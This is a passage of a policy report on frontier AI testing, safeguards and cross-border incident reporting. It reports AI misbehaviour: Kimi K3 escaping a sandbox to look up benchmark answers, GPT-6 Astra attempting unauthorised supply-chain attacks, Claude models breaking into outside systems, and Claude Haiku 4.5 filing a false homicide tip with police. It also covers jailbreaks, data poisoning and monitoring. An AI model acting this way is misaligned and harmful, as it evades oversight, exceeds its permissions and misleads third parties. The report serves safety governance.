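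According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judges graded differently from people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, more often than the judge in the second exercise. They were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than people, so a correction worked out in one language may make the grading worse in another.

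### Which settings changed the hacking scores

The hacking tests were closer to a controlled experiment. British, EU and Australian teams gave two models, E and F, the 40 tasks in Cybench and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. They began with ten attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), then changed one setting at a time.

On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. With only one attempt per task, luck would have decided the result on about half the tasks. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but changed little between five and ten.

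**Token limits.** Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, which suggested that the limit was too low. To check, the teams counted how many successful runs would have fitted within smaller budgets. Both models had stopped benefiting before 1 million tokens. Doubling Model E's budget to 5 million barely helped because, as its transcripts showed, it often repeated the same reasoning or command. The 1 million figure is out of date, since AISI found in 2026 that larger budgets did raise measured capability. Evaluators can still use the same calculation to check whether a token limit is lowering a newer model's score.

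The teams removed either the tool for running Python programs or the tools for typing system commands, but left the underlying software in place. Scores fell only slightly because the agents found workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line. These workarounds used many more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode and Model F used 120 times as many. Removing a tool and setting a tight token limit together might therefore lower scores much more than either change would alone.

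Extra prompt instructions to reason step by step did not help. On Intercode, Model E's average fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F's from 56.5% to 55.6% or 50.8%, depending on the wording. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool.

**Temperature** controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's Intercode score by about 39%, while Model F's score changed little. But Model F also had other settings that limited its choice of words, so the comparison did not isolate temperature. In their key findings, Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F, which contradicts their own analysis. Readers could resolve such discrepancies if the scores for each run were public. In the leaks and fraud strand, South Korea found no significant effect from temperature, so a setting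 with no significant effect in one test still needs checking in another.

Faults in the test may have lowered the scores as well. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test computers in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable agents might have worked around such faults, in which case the difference between models' scores would partly reflect that ability.

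### Two institutes repeat the comparison

The July 2025 exercise appears to be the Network's latest, but Singapore and South Korea have since jointly tested agents on routine office work. They checked whether the agents would leak data without being attacked, for instance by sending a company's private notes to the other side in a negotiation.

The two institutes used the same scenarios and models but built their own test environments. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) reports that in the first round, the best model completed 39% of its runs fully correctly and safely in Singapore but only 8% in South Korea. In the second round, both institutes used the same AI judge and found the same model safest, but a different model met the most correctness criteria in each country, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM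 Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). A buyer or regulator might have chosen a different model depending on which institute's results they saw.

These rounds improved on the earlier grading. For each task, the institutes wrote specific yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained an access key, instead of asking whether the agent had leaked "sensitive information". In the first round, people checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge on 18% of safety criteria at both institutes, and on 6% or 7% of correctness criteria. The tasks differed from those in the third exercise, so the new criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

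The institutes also scored correctness and safety separately and counted how often they could not test safety. For example, they could not test whether an agent would leak information in an email if it never sent one. In the first round, the weakest model failed so early in South Korea's runs that 82% of its safety criteria never applied. It met 28 of the remaining 47, so its 60% pass rate rests on few criteria.

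In a separate 2026 challenge in Singapore, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### A procedure for the next exercise

Suppose several institutes want to know whether an agent breaks into a simulated network as often with Korean instructions as with English ones. The earlier exercises suggest the following procedure:

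1. **Fix the question.** Write down the comparison, the main score and the planned analysis before anyone runs the test. Members discussed registering their plans in this way after the first exercise.
2. **Check the tasks.** Confirm that each task is solvable in both languages. Native speakers should adapt the task and its tools together, then try them out.
3. **Share tasks and code.** Every institute runs the same version of the model with the same settings. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the institutes compare logs until they find the cause.
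4. **Build one independent version.** At least one institute writes its own code from the written description, because shared code can give everyone the same wrong answer.
5. **Vary one setting at a time.** Each institute takes a different setting, starting with a few representative tasks. Five attempts per task is a reasonable minimum. The institutes then test the combinations most likely to interact, such as fewer tools and a lower token limit.
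6. **Compare graders.** Two people grade a sample without seeing the AI judge's verdict or each other's. The institutes report the judge's misses and false alarms separately for each language.
7. **Publish what is safe.** This should include the settings, the score for every attempt, the known faults and a selection of transcripts. If a log contains a working attack, outsiders can get its score and a short description instead.

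Human grading would be the largest burden. In the third exercise, testing two models on 156 tasks in nine languages produced 2,808 runs to read. An institute with few staff could grade a random sample, plus every run on which two AI judges disagree. The random sample is essential because two lenient judges will often make the same mistake.

Institutes should also name the model behind each score. In the second exercise, they named the two models but did not reveal which score belonged to which, and in the third they did not name the models at all. Anonymity probably made it easier to publish poor results, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Institutes can clearly be open about the rest of the method, since Singapore has published its own tasks and code from its work with South Korea.

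### What the institutes have not tested together

None of the three exercises showed whether two institutes would agree that a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Most of the tasks were public, and the hacking puzzles were far easier than an attack on a defended network. Members have not jointly run studies of how much a model helps people with biological work, where the choice of volunteers could affect the results as much as any software setting.

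The United States and Britain came closest to running the same tests together when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. They shared their findings with the developers, but NIST described their work on o1 as "separate but complementary tests". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) says the same of Claude, and it cites only American results for Claude's biological abilities. Separate tests can examine more than one institute could alone, but they cannot show whether both institutes would get the same result from the same test.

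Secrecy now makes it harder to compare results directly. Under CAISI's agreements of May 2026, developers may give the US government versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. If another country's institute gets only the ordinary version, CAISI and that institute could reach opposite conclusions even if they ask identical questions.

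Institutes can share some private tests, as France did when it let Britain run its cybersecurity benchmark for the second exercise. For questions too dangerous to hand over, two institutes could first compare their scores and grading on a harmless test in the same format, such as one on routine laboratory work with a safe bacterium. Each would then run its own secret questions on the same version of the model and tell the other only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. Agreement on the harmless test would not guarantee agreement on the secret ones, but if the institutes disagreed on it, they would need to fix the fault before either relied on its secret result.

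## Reducing risk with safeguards, security and limits on use

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to reduce the risk or hold the model back. The developer can change the training data, the model, and the system through which people use it, and can strengthen its own security. Governments and other companies can also make society harder to attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls this approach "defense in depth", a term from security engineering that means if one layer of protection fails, another should still stop the harm.

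Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack. The model refuses 90% of the requests, a filter blocks 90% of those that remain, and staff who review accounts catch 90% of the rest. If the layers fail independently, one request gets through. But if any wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter, ten get through. A developer may therefore greatly overestimate its protection if it doesn't test whether its safeguards fail together.

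### Training data

Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is the closest AI developers come to inherently safe design, which Guide 51 ranks above guards and warnings.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to weaken the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters, to find and exploit software flaws while keeping its general programming skill. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and reward. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

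To measure the effect of these cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and their predecessor, K3, 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

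The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that would barely slow an attacker who can choose between targets. If real targets were like the test tasks and the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried two targets would break into at least one 99% of the time with the uncut version and 96% of the time with the released one. The effect was probably small because a model that can find and repair a flaw already has most of the skill needed to exploit it.

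Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It met that aim on its own test, where another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. However, Koessler and colleagues warned about this kind of moving baseline. If every developer may match the most dangerous model already available, the cuts do little to reduce total danger.

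Filtering seems to work better when the dangerous knowledge is specialised. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The filtered models were meaningfully worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. The effect grew as the models increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

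Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, which may robustly lack knowledge of a complex scientific subject but still pick up simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Filters also make mistakes, handle some languages badly and struggle with text that is harmful only in certain contexts. Developers also have to watch for deliberately planted material, since AISI and its research partners found that poisoning training data may be easier than experts had believed.

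### The model

Developers next train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to behave as they intend. Some now publish the intended behaviour in a model specification. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing one and lists eight open problems. Without a specification, testers may be unable to tell whether a model that helped with a doubtful request malfunctioned or did what its developer wanted.

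Red-teamers test refusals by trying to get around them, and they still often succeed. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. In December 2025, AISI said safeguards appeared to be improving, according to Computer Weekly. Two months later, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, meaning attacks that work on many different requests.

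Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Ziosi and colleagues report that existing methods suppress the ability in most situations but that determined users can bring it back. A developer that mistakes suppression for removal may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Training a model on human approval can also teach it to flatter users instead of telling them the truth. Most tests cover short exchanges and can miss harm that builds up over time. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, records showed that ChatGPT had given harmful advice in many separate chats over several months. A tester who looked at one chat at a time might not have seen the pattern.

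Strong outer filters can hide weaknesses in the underlying model, so evaluators need versions with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI gave such versions to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that the version with every safeguard in place refused all of a set of requests for help evading biosecurity screening, while an early version with the outer filters off rarely refused.

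SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that set even without the filters. Before the update, a single failure of the filters could have exposed a model that would help with such requests. An evaluator with access only to the finished product would have missed this problem.

### The deployed system

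When people use a model through a company's service, the company can screen requests and answers, monitor accounts, restrict tools, and limit the riskiest uses to verified customers. These controls are easier to update than a trained model, but the company has to maintain them as users and models change.

Evaluators have to measure how often filters block legitimate work as well as how often they stop harm, because a filter that refused every request would block all the dangerous ones but be useless. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests both with 542 prompts in three groups: topics so dangerous that the testers think developers should restrict them, topics suitable for verified researchers, and ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about.

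The share of harmless prompts a model answers can change after release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most scores stayed fairly steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November. A test at launch would not have shown this, so a standard should require repeated tests.

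Unlike a filter, a monitor prevents a dangerous action only if a person or another system responds in time. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. It warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. Developers can test a monitor by having a red team try to get prohibited actions past it, then measuring how many it catches and how quickly staff intervene.

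Agents also need limits on what they can access. A companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In the earlier example of the water company, this would have kept the administrator's password away from the agent. With interruptibility, the pause would have cut off the agent's access to the pumps instead of relying on the agent to obey.

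### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. The theft of a closed model therefore resembles an open-weight release that nobody assessed or agreed to.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* from July 2024 collects basic security practices from its member companies. These practices include giving each person and program only the access they need, requiring at least two administrators to approve critical tasks, and watching for unusual behaviour by staff. The Forum also names specific technology, such as AES-256 encryption for stored weights. Encryption alone is not enough, because someone authorised to run the model may also be able to copy it.

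Companies test these defences by hiring people to attack them and by searching for signs that an intruder is already inside. A failed attack shows only that those attackers could not get in with the time and tools they had.

Graded security levels build on that point by defining each level by the attacker it should stop. A common scale could look like this:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a test |
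|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur using known methods | A check of basic controls and software updates |
| 2 | A professional criminal group | A simulated break-in from outside |
| 3 | A criminal group with help from an employee | A simulated theft by someone with ordinary staff access |
| 4 | A well-funded state intelligence service | A long exercise by government specialists |

A standard could require level 2 for one capability threshold and level 4 for a more dangerous one. Governments could agree on the scale even if they disagreed about which models needed which level.

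Graded security levels are a strong candidate for a common standard because they draw on decades of experience. Auditors already assess companies against security standards such as ISO 27001, and eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover the security of model weights. Weight security is also easier to negotiate than manipulation or free speech because it does not require agreement on how a model should behave.

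RAND says that competitive pressure and inconsistent practices cast doubt on whether companies will protect their models adequately without common US requirements, but that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep out small firms. Grading the requirements by model capability partly addresses that objection, because a start-up with a weak model would not have to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service.

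The highest security level would be the hardest to verify. Few organisations can simulate an attack by a state, and a developer would be unwise to show its defences to a government that might attack it. American and Chinese companies could still use the same definitions and have their own countries' authorities test their security, but neither country would have much reason to trust the other's certificates.

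### Defences outside the company

Defences in wider society can make an attack fail even when a model has helped to plan it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers such defences against biological threats, including screening orders of synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and preparing a response. Screening can stop a customer from obtaining a dangerous sequence whether the advice came from a closed model, a stolen one or a textbook.

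Governments can test screening by placing harmless decoy orders, and test outbreak response by running exercises. Real emergencies also provide evidence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring. Screening fails if a customer can find a supplier that does not screen, so international agreement would make it much more effective.

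The main defence against cyberattacks is to repair flaws before attackers use them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that using AI to find flaws can protect essential services only if operators can identify the affected systems and install the repairs. A hospital that cannot switch off its old software for an update gains little from a model that finds the flaw a month earlier.

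Wider defences are slow to build and developers do not control them, so a company deciding whether to release a model should not count on a defence that doesn't exist yet.

### Open-weight models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor every user, block an account or recall the model. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that users can often remove separate safety filters and undo, with little computing, the protections that developers add late in training. Removing harmful data before training is among the most promising alternatives because it often takes much more computing to undo. Some developers have used this filtering to justify releasing their weights.

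The protein experiment shows why they should test that justification. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the missing viral families and recovered the lost performance. This took about $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with size, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly a thousand times larger than the largest model in the experiment, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of restoring Kimi's lost hacking ability. The retraining also required the relevant data. But a developer that wants to rely on filtering should measure the cost of undoing it before publishing the weights, because it cannot add a stronger safeguard to copies people have already downloaded.

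The case for openness is also strong. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software for flaws. Researchers can examine an open model more closely than one they reach through a company's service, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records abroad. Open weights also give countries that build no frontier models access to one that a foreign company or government cannot switch off. These benefits would make it hard to win wide support for a common rule against publishing capable models.

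The Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, tries to accommodate both sides. Its developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove or circumvent safeguards and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes". This is useful recognition from companies that include Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. However, the developers do not promise to test for this risk or to withhold a model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

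China may add restrictions of its own. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious software, and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically, according to InternetUA. If regulators decided that a capable model's weights fell under the ban, a Chinese developer would find it hard to comply while letting anyone download them.

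Defenders have some time to prepare before open models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability, operators of essential services should therefore assume that anyone may be able to download a model with similar ability within half a year.

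A developer can also host a model itself before publishing the weights. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own service and planned to publish the weights within 12 days. A longer period would give outside testers time to find problems while the developer could still fix them. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer should have experts try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model, then decide whether to release the weights based on what the altered model can do.

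### Training and internal use

Safeguards that begin at release come too late for some risks. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During such a period, an employee could misuse the model, someone could steal it, or it could take actions nobody intended. Staff may also give the model more access than any customer would get, because they want it to write code and run experiments.

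Some models have already escaped the isolated computing environments meant to contain them. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 got out of a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A developer might first see such behaviour while still training the model.

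AISI argued in October 2026 that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge during development. It called for new technical practices and controls, which it wants to develop with companies rather than mandate. The tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI had just introduced for its own tests are also good candidates for use in training runs.

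OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when it releases them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access. It also recommends removing the leadership's ability to override the company's safety advisory group.

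Outsiders know little about how companies make these decisions. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers suspect companies may largely lack formal procedures for approving internal use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice now all require developers to plan for risks from internal use and report on them, and IAPS has drafted a guide to writing one report that would suit all three. Britain has no equivalent law, and the Commons committee listed weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in the country's framework.

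The Paris developers' promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use is a useful addition if they rehearse it. A shutdown switch does little if the agent has already copied its work to another machine, or if the only person allowed to use the switch can't be reached.

### Prescribing a measure or a result

A standard can prescribe specific measures or the results that safeguards must achieve. It could require developers to encrypt stored weights with AES-256, which an assessor can check quickly and which tells a small company exactly what it needs. It could instead require a safeguard to withstand, for example, 150 hours of expert attempts to bypass it, and let the developer choose the method.

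Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would have complied with a rule requiring developers to remove cyberattack material from training data, but it would have broken a rule allowing open-weight models to solve at most half of the tasks in the same hacking test.

The two kinds of rule also respond differently when technology changes:

| What changes | Rule: filter all requests and answers | Rule: withstand 150 hours of expert effort |
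|---|---|---|
| Attackers get better tools | The developer still complies with a weakened filter | The safeguard fails its next test, if the testers use the new tools |
| Someone invents a better safeguard | The developer must keep the filter and has little reason to add the new safeguard | The developer can switch |
| The model becomes more dangerous | The requirement stays the same | The requirement stays the same, so the standard's authors must raise the number |
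| The developer publishes the weights | Users can remove the filter | Testers must also try to alter the model |

Requirements that specify results are harder to write well. For example, a standard that sets a minimum time for defeating a safeguard should use the shortest time any team takes, because an attacker needs only the quickest method, and once someone has published it others may be able to repeat it in minutes. If three teams take 40, 150 and 300 hours, the safeguard should fail a 150-hour minimum, even though the average of 163 hours would pass.

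Hours of human effort will also become a worse measure as AI does more of the attacker's work. An expert might spend ten minutes starting an automated search that runs for a week. Testers should record the computing cost and the skill required as well as the time. For open-weight models, the most useful figure may be the cost of undoing a safeguard. If there had been a common minimum of $100,000, it would have been immediately clear that the protein models' safeguard, which cost $80 to undo, was inadequate.

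Safeguard requirements need a test of whether they have been met. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic's safeguards for deploying models at its ASL-3 safety level included red-teaming, monitoring and fast repairs, but only as high-level outcomes with no measurable procedure. OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. Two companies could honestly claim to follow requirements like these while offering very different protection.

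ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a proposal for US law, would let a regulator update standards as best practice improves but never let them fall below a level already set. This works well for standards that require a particular result, because a developer could replace an outdated safeguard as long as the new one was at least as strong. It works less well when a standard requires a specific technology. If researchers found a serious weakness in a required encryption method, the developer would need permission to abandon it quickly.

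The best approach is to prescribe measures where the technology is mature and results where it is still changing. Basic security belongs in the first group, and protection against jailbreaks in the second. A common standard could already require developers to:

- use a shared scale for the security of model weights, with named measures at the lower levels and simulated attacks at the higher ones;
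- test safeguards separately and together, and report the shortest time and lowest cost of defeating them;
- repeat the tests after release and report how often safeguards block legitimate requests;
- try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards before publishing the weights, and assess the altered model;
- assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access, and rehearse a shutdown.

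The standard should not yet set one minimum number of hours for every safeguard. Testing teams differ too much in skill, and nobody has shown how many hours correspond to an acceptable risk. If developers report their results in the same form for a year or two, the people writing the standard will have evidence for choosing a number.

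## Reporting incidents across borders

When a safeguard fails, the developer may at first be the only one who knows how. Incident reports let other developers and governments check whether they have the same problem. Analysts can also use them to improve risk estimates that now depend heavily on test scores and expert judgement. Writing a proper report requires the developer to investigate the failure, which helps it fix the cause.

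Four incidents at Anthropic illustrate why other developers need to be warned when something goes wrong. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so other developers using its tests might have had the same fault.

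The search for those incidents also shows that analysts can't estimate a risk from a count alone. They need to know how many transcripts the developer searched and what the model was doing in them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. That lowered the rate to one in 120 million, partly because many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

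### Incidents, near misses and precursor signals

The OECD defines an AI incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the four kinds of harm covered: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defines a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so.

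The EU Code of Practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Paris Declaration uses the term "precursor signal", which has no agreed definition. It could usefully mean any observation that serious harm has become more likely, even if no single event came close to causing it.

In the earlier example of the water company, the stopped pumps were an incident. If an engineer had disconnected the agent just before it installed the update, that would have been a near miss. If the developer noticed that its new model searched for passwords twice as often as the old one, that would be a precursor signal.

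### The rules in force

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that sign the Code | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Anyone |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, or any authority that adopts the format |
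| What | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Incidents and hazards |
| How soon | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No deadline |
| Near misses | Only as data connected to a serious incident | Not required | Accepted as hazards |

The EU deadlines are in Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They depend on the type of harm:

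- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

A developer has to report an incident even if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response, while the root cause analysis can come later. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has provided a reporting form since November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

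The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists similar deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days under these rules. In its draft guidance on them, the European Commission (2025) aims to align the rules with the OECD framework wherever possible, but the guidance does not cover general-purpose models. If a high-risk product built on a frontier model caused a death, the product's maker and the model's developer might therefore have to file different reports on the same event.

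SB 53 requires developers to report a much narrower set of incidents. A critical safety incident is tampering with or stealing a frontier model's weights in a way that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

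The OECD framework is a data format and imposes no duty on anyone. The OECD chose its 29 fields from 88 candidates and made seven compulsory: the title, description, link to the AI system, submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the model are optional. Making them optional makes the form easier for the public to complete, but without them it is hard to tell whether reports from two countries describe the same event.

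### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page described no suspect (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

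Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and notified the police on 7 October, CBS News reports. The police, who had known nothing about the tip until then, called the delay unacceptable. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that investigators had never received it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

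The EU Code would probably not have required a report. The tip did not lead to any deaths, disruption of essential services or break-ins to computer systems. If police had detained an innocent person because of it, the rule on fundamental rights might have applied, but Commitment 9 does not specify whether an incident outside the EU counts. The tip was arguably a near miss, but the Code covers data on near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident.

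SB 53 would not have required a report either, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below California's compute threshold. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold. Under the OECD framework, Anthropic, the police or a journalist could have submitted the tip as a hazard, but none of them had to.

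Anthropic could have met the 15-day deadlines had they applied. Both start when the developer learns of the incident, so it would have had until 13 October. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed anything. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the SB 53 deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would have been 2 August, but under the statute the 15 days start at discovery. Counting from the incident would be unfair, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A better rule would require developers to review their logs promptly, for example within a week of any test in which a model had internet access.

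The case exposes two other gaps. Neither Commitment 9 nor SB 53's reporting section requires a developer to notify the people affected, unless the affected party is also the authority it must notify under SB 53's 24-hour rule. Both also place the reporting duty on developers, although outside evaluators can cause incidents too, as Britain's AISI did in its July hacking tests.

A more serious problem is that the rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The four Claude break-ins might have fallen under the EU's five-day rule if the breaches counted as "serious", but without injury or catastrophic loss they would probably fall outside SB 53. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight escalation criteria on ten incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and found that common ways of designing such criteria lead people to miss incidents systematically. Rules could avoid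 some of this by listing events that developers must report whatever the outcome, such as a model acting on an outside system without permission. Such a rule would have covered the break-ins and, with suitable wording, the false tip.

### How aviation and computer security share near misses

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

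The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

An AI reporting system could also separate the people who collect reports of near misses from those who impose fines. Removing companies' names from the reports would help less, because there are few frontier developers. The experts who led the EU chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its strictest rules. Anyone who knew the industry could often guess which of them had filed a report, so developers would need a legal promise of confidentiality instead.

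Computer security deals with many problems before they cause harm. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. The flaw gets a public reference number, or CVE, so that people in different countries and companies can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Someone sending a warning can use the colour-coded labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely recipients may share it.

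AI developers and governments could adopt reference numbers and sharing labels immediately. The 90-day delay is harder to copy. A software company can usually close a flaw with an update, but an AI developer may not know how to train a weakness out of its model. The same attack may also work on competitors' models and on downloaded copies of open-weight ones.

### Mandatory or voluntary, public or confidential

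If reporting is only voluntary, companies with a lot to hide have little reason to do it. Mandatory reporting alone gives companies no reason to report incidents below the threshold, and a company may argue that its incident falls below it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine systems in safety-critical industries, considers roles for both. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. That seems right for frontier AI. Developers would have to report serious incidents and a few clearly defined near misses, while staff, customers and the public could report anything else.

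California exempts its incident reports from its public records law. The first annual summary, which the State of California lists as due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public might not be able to see the incident reports. An annual summary also comes too late to warn anyone. Authorities could publish a short account of each serious incident within weeks and keep the technical details confidential.

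### One hub or linked national systems

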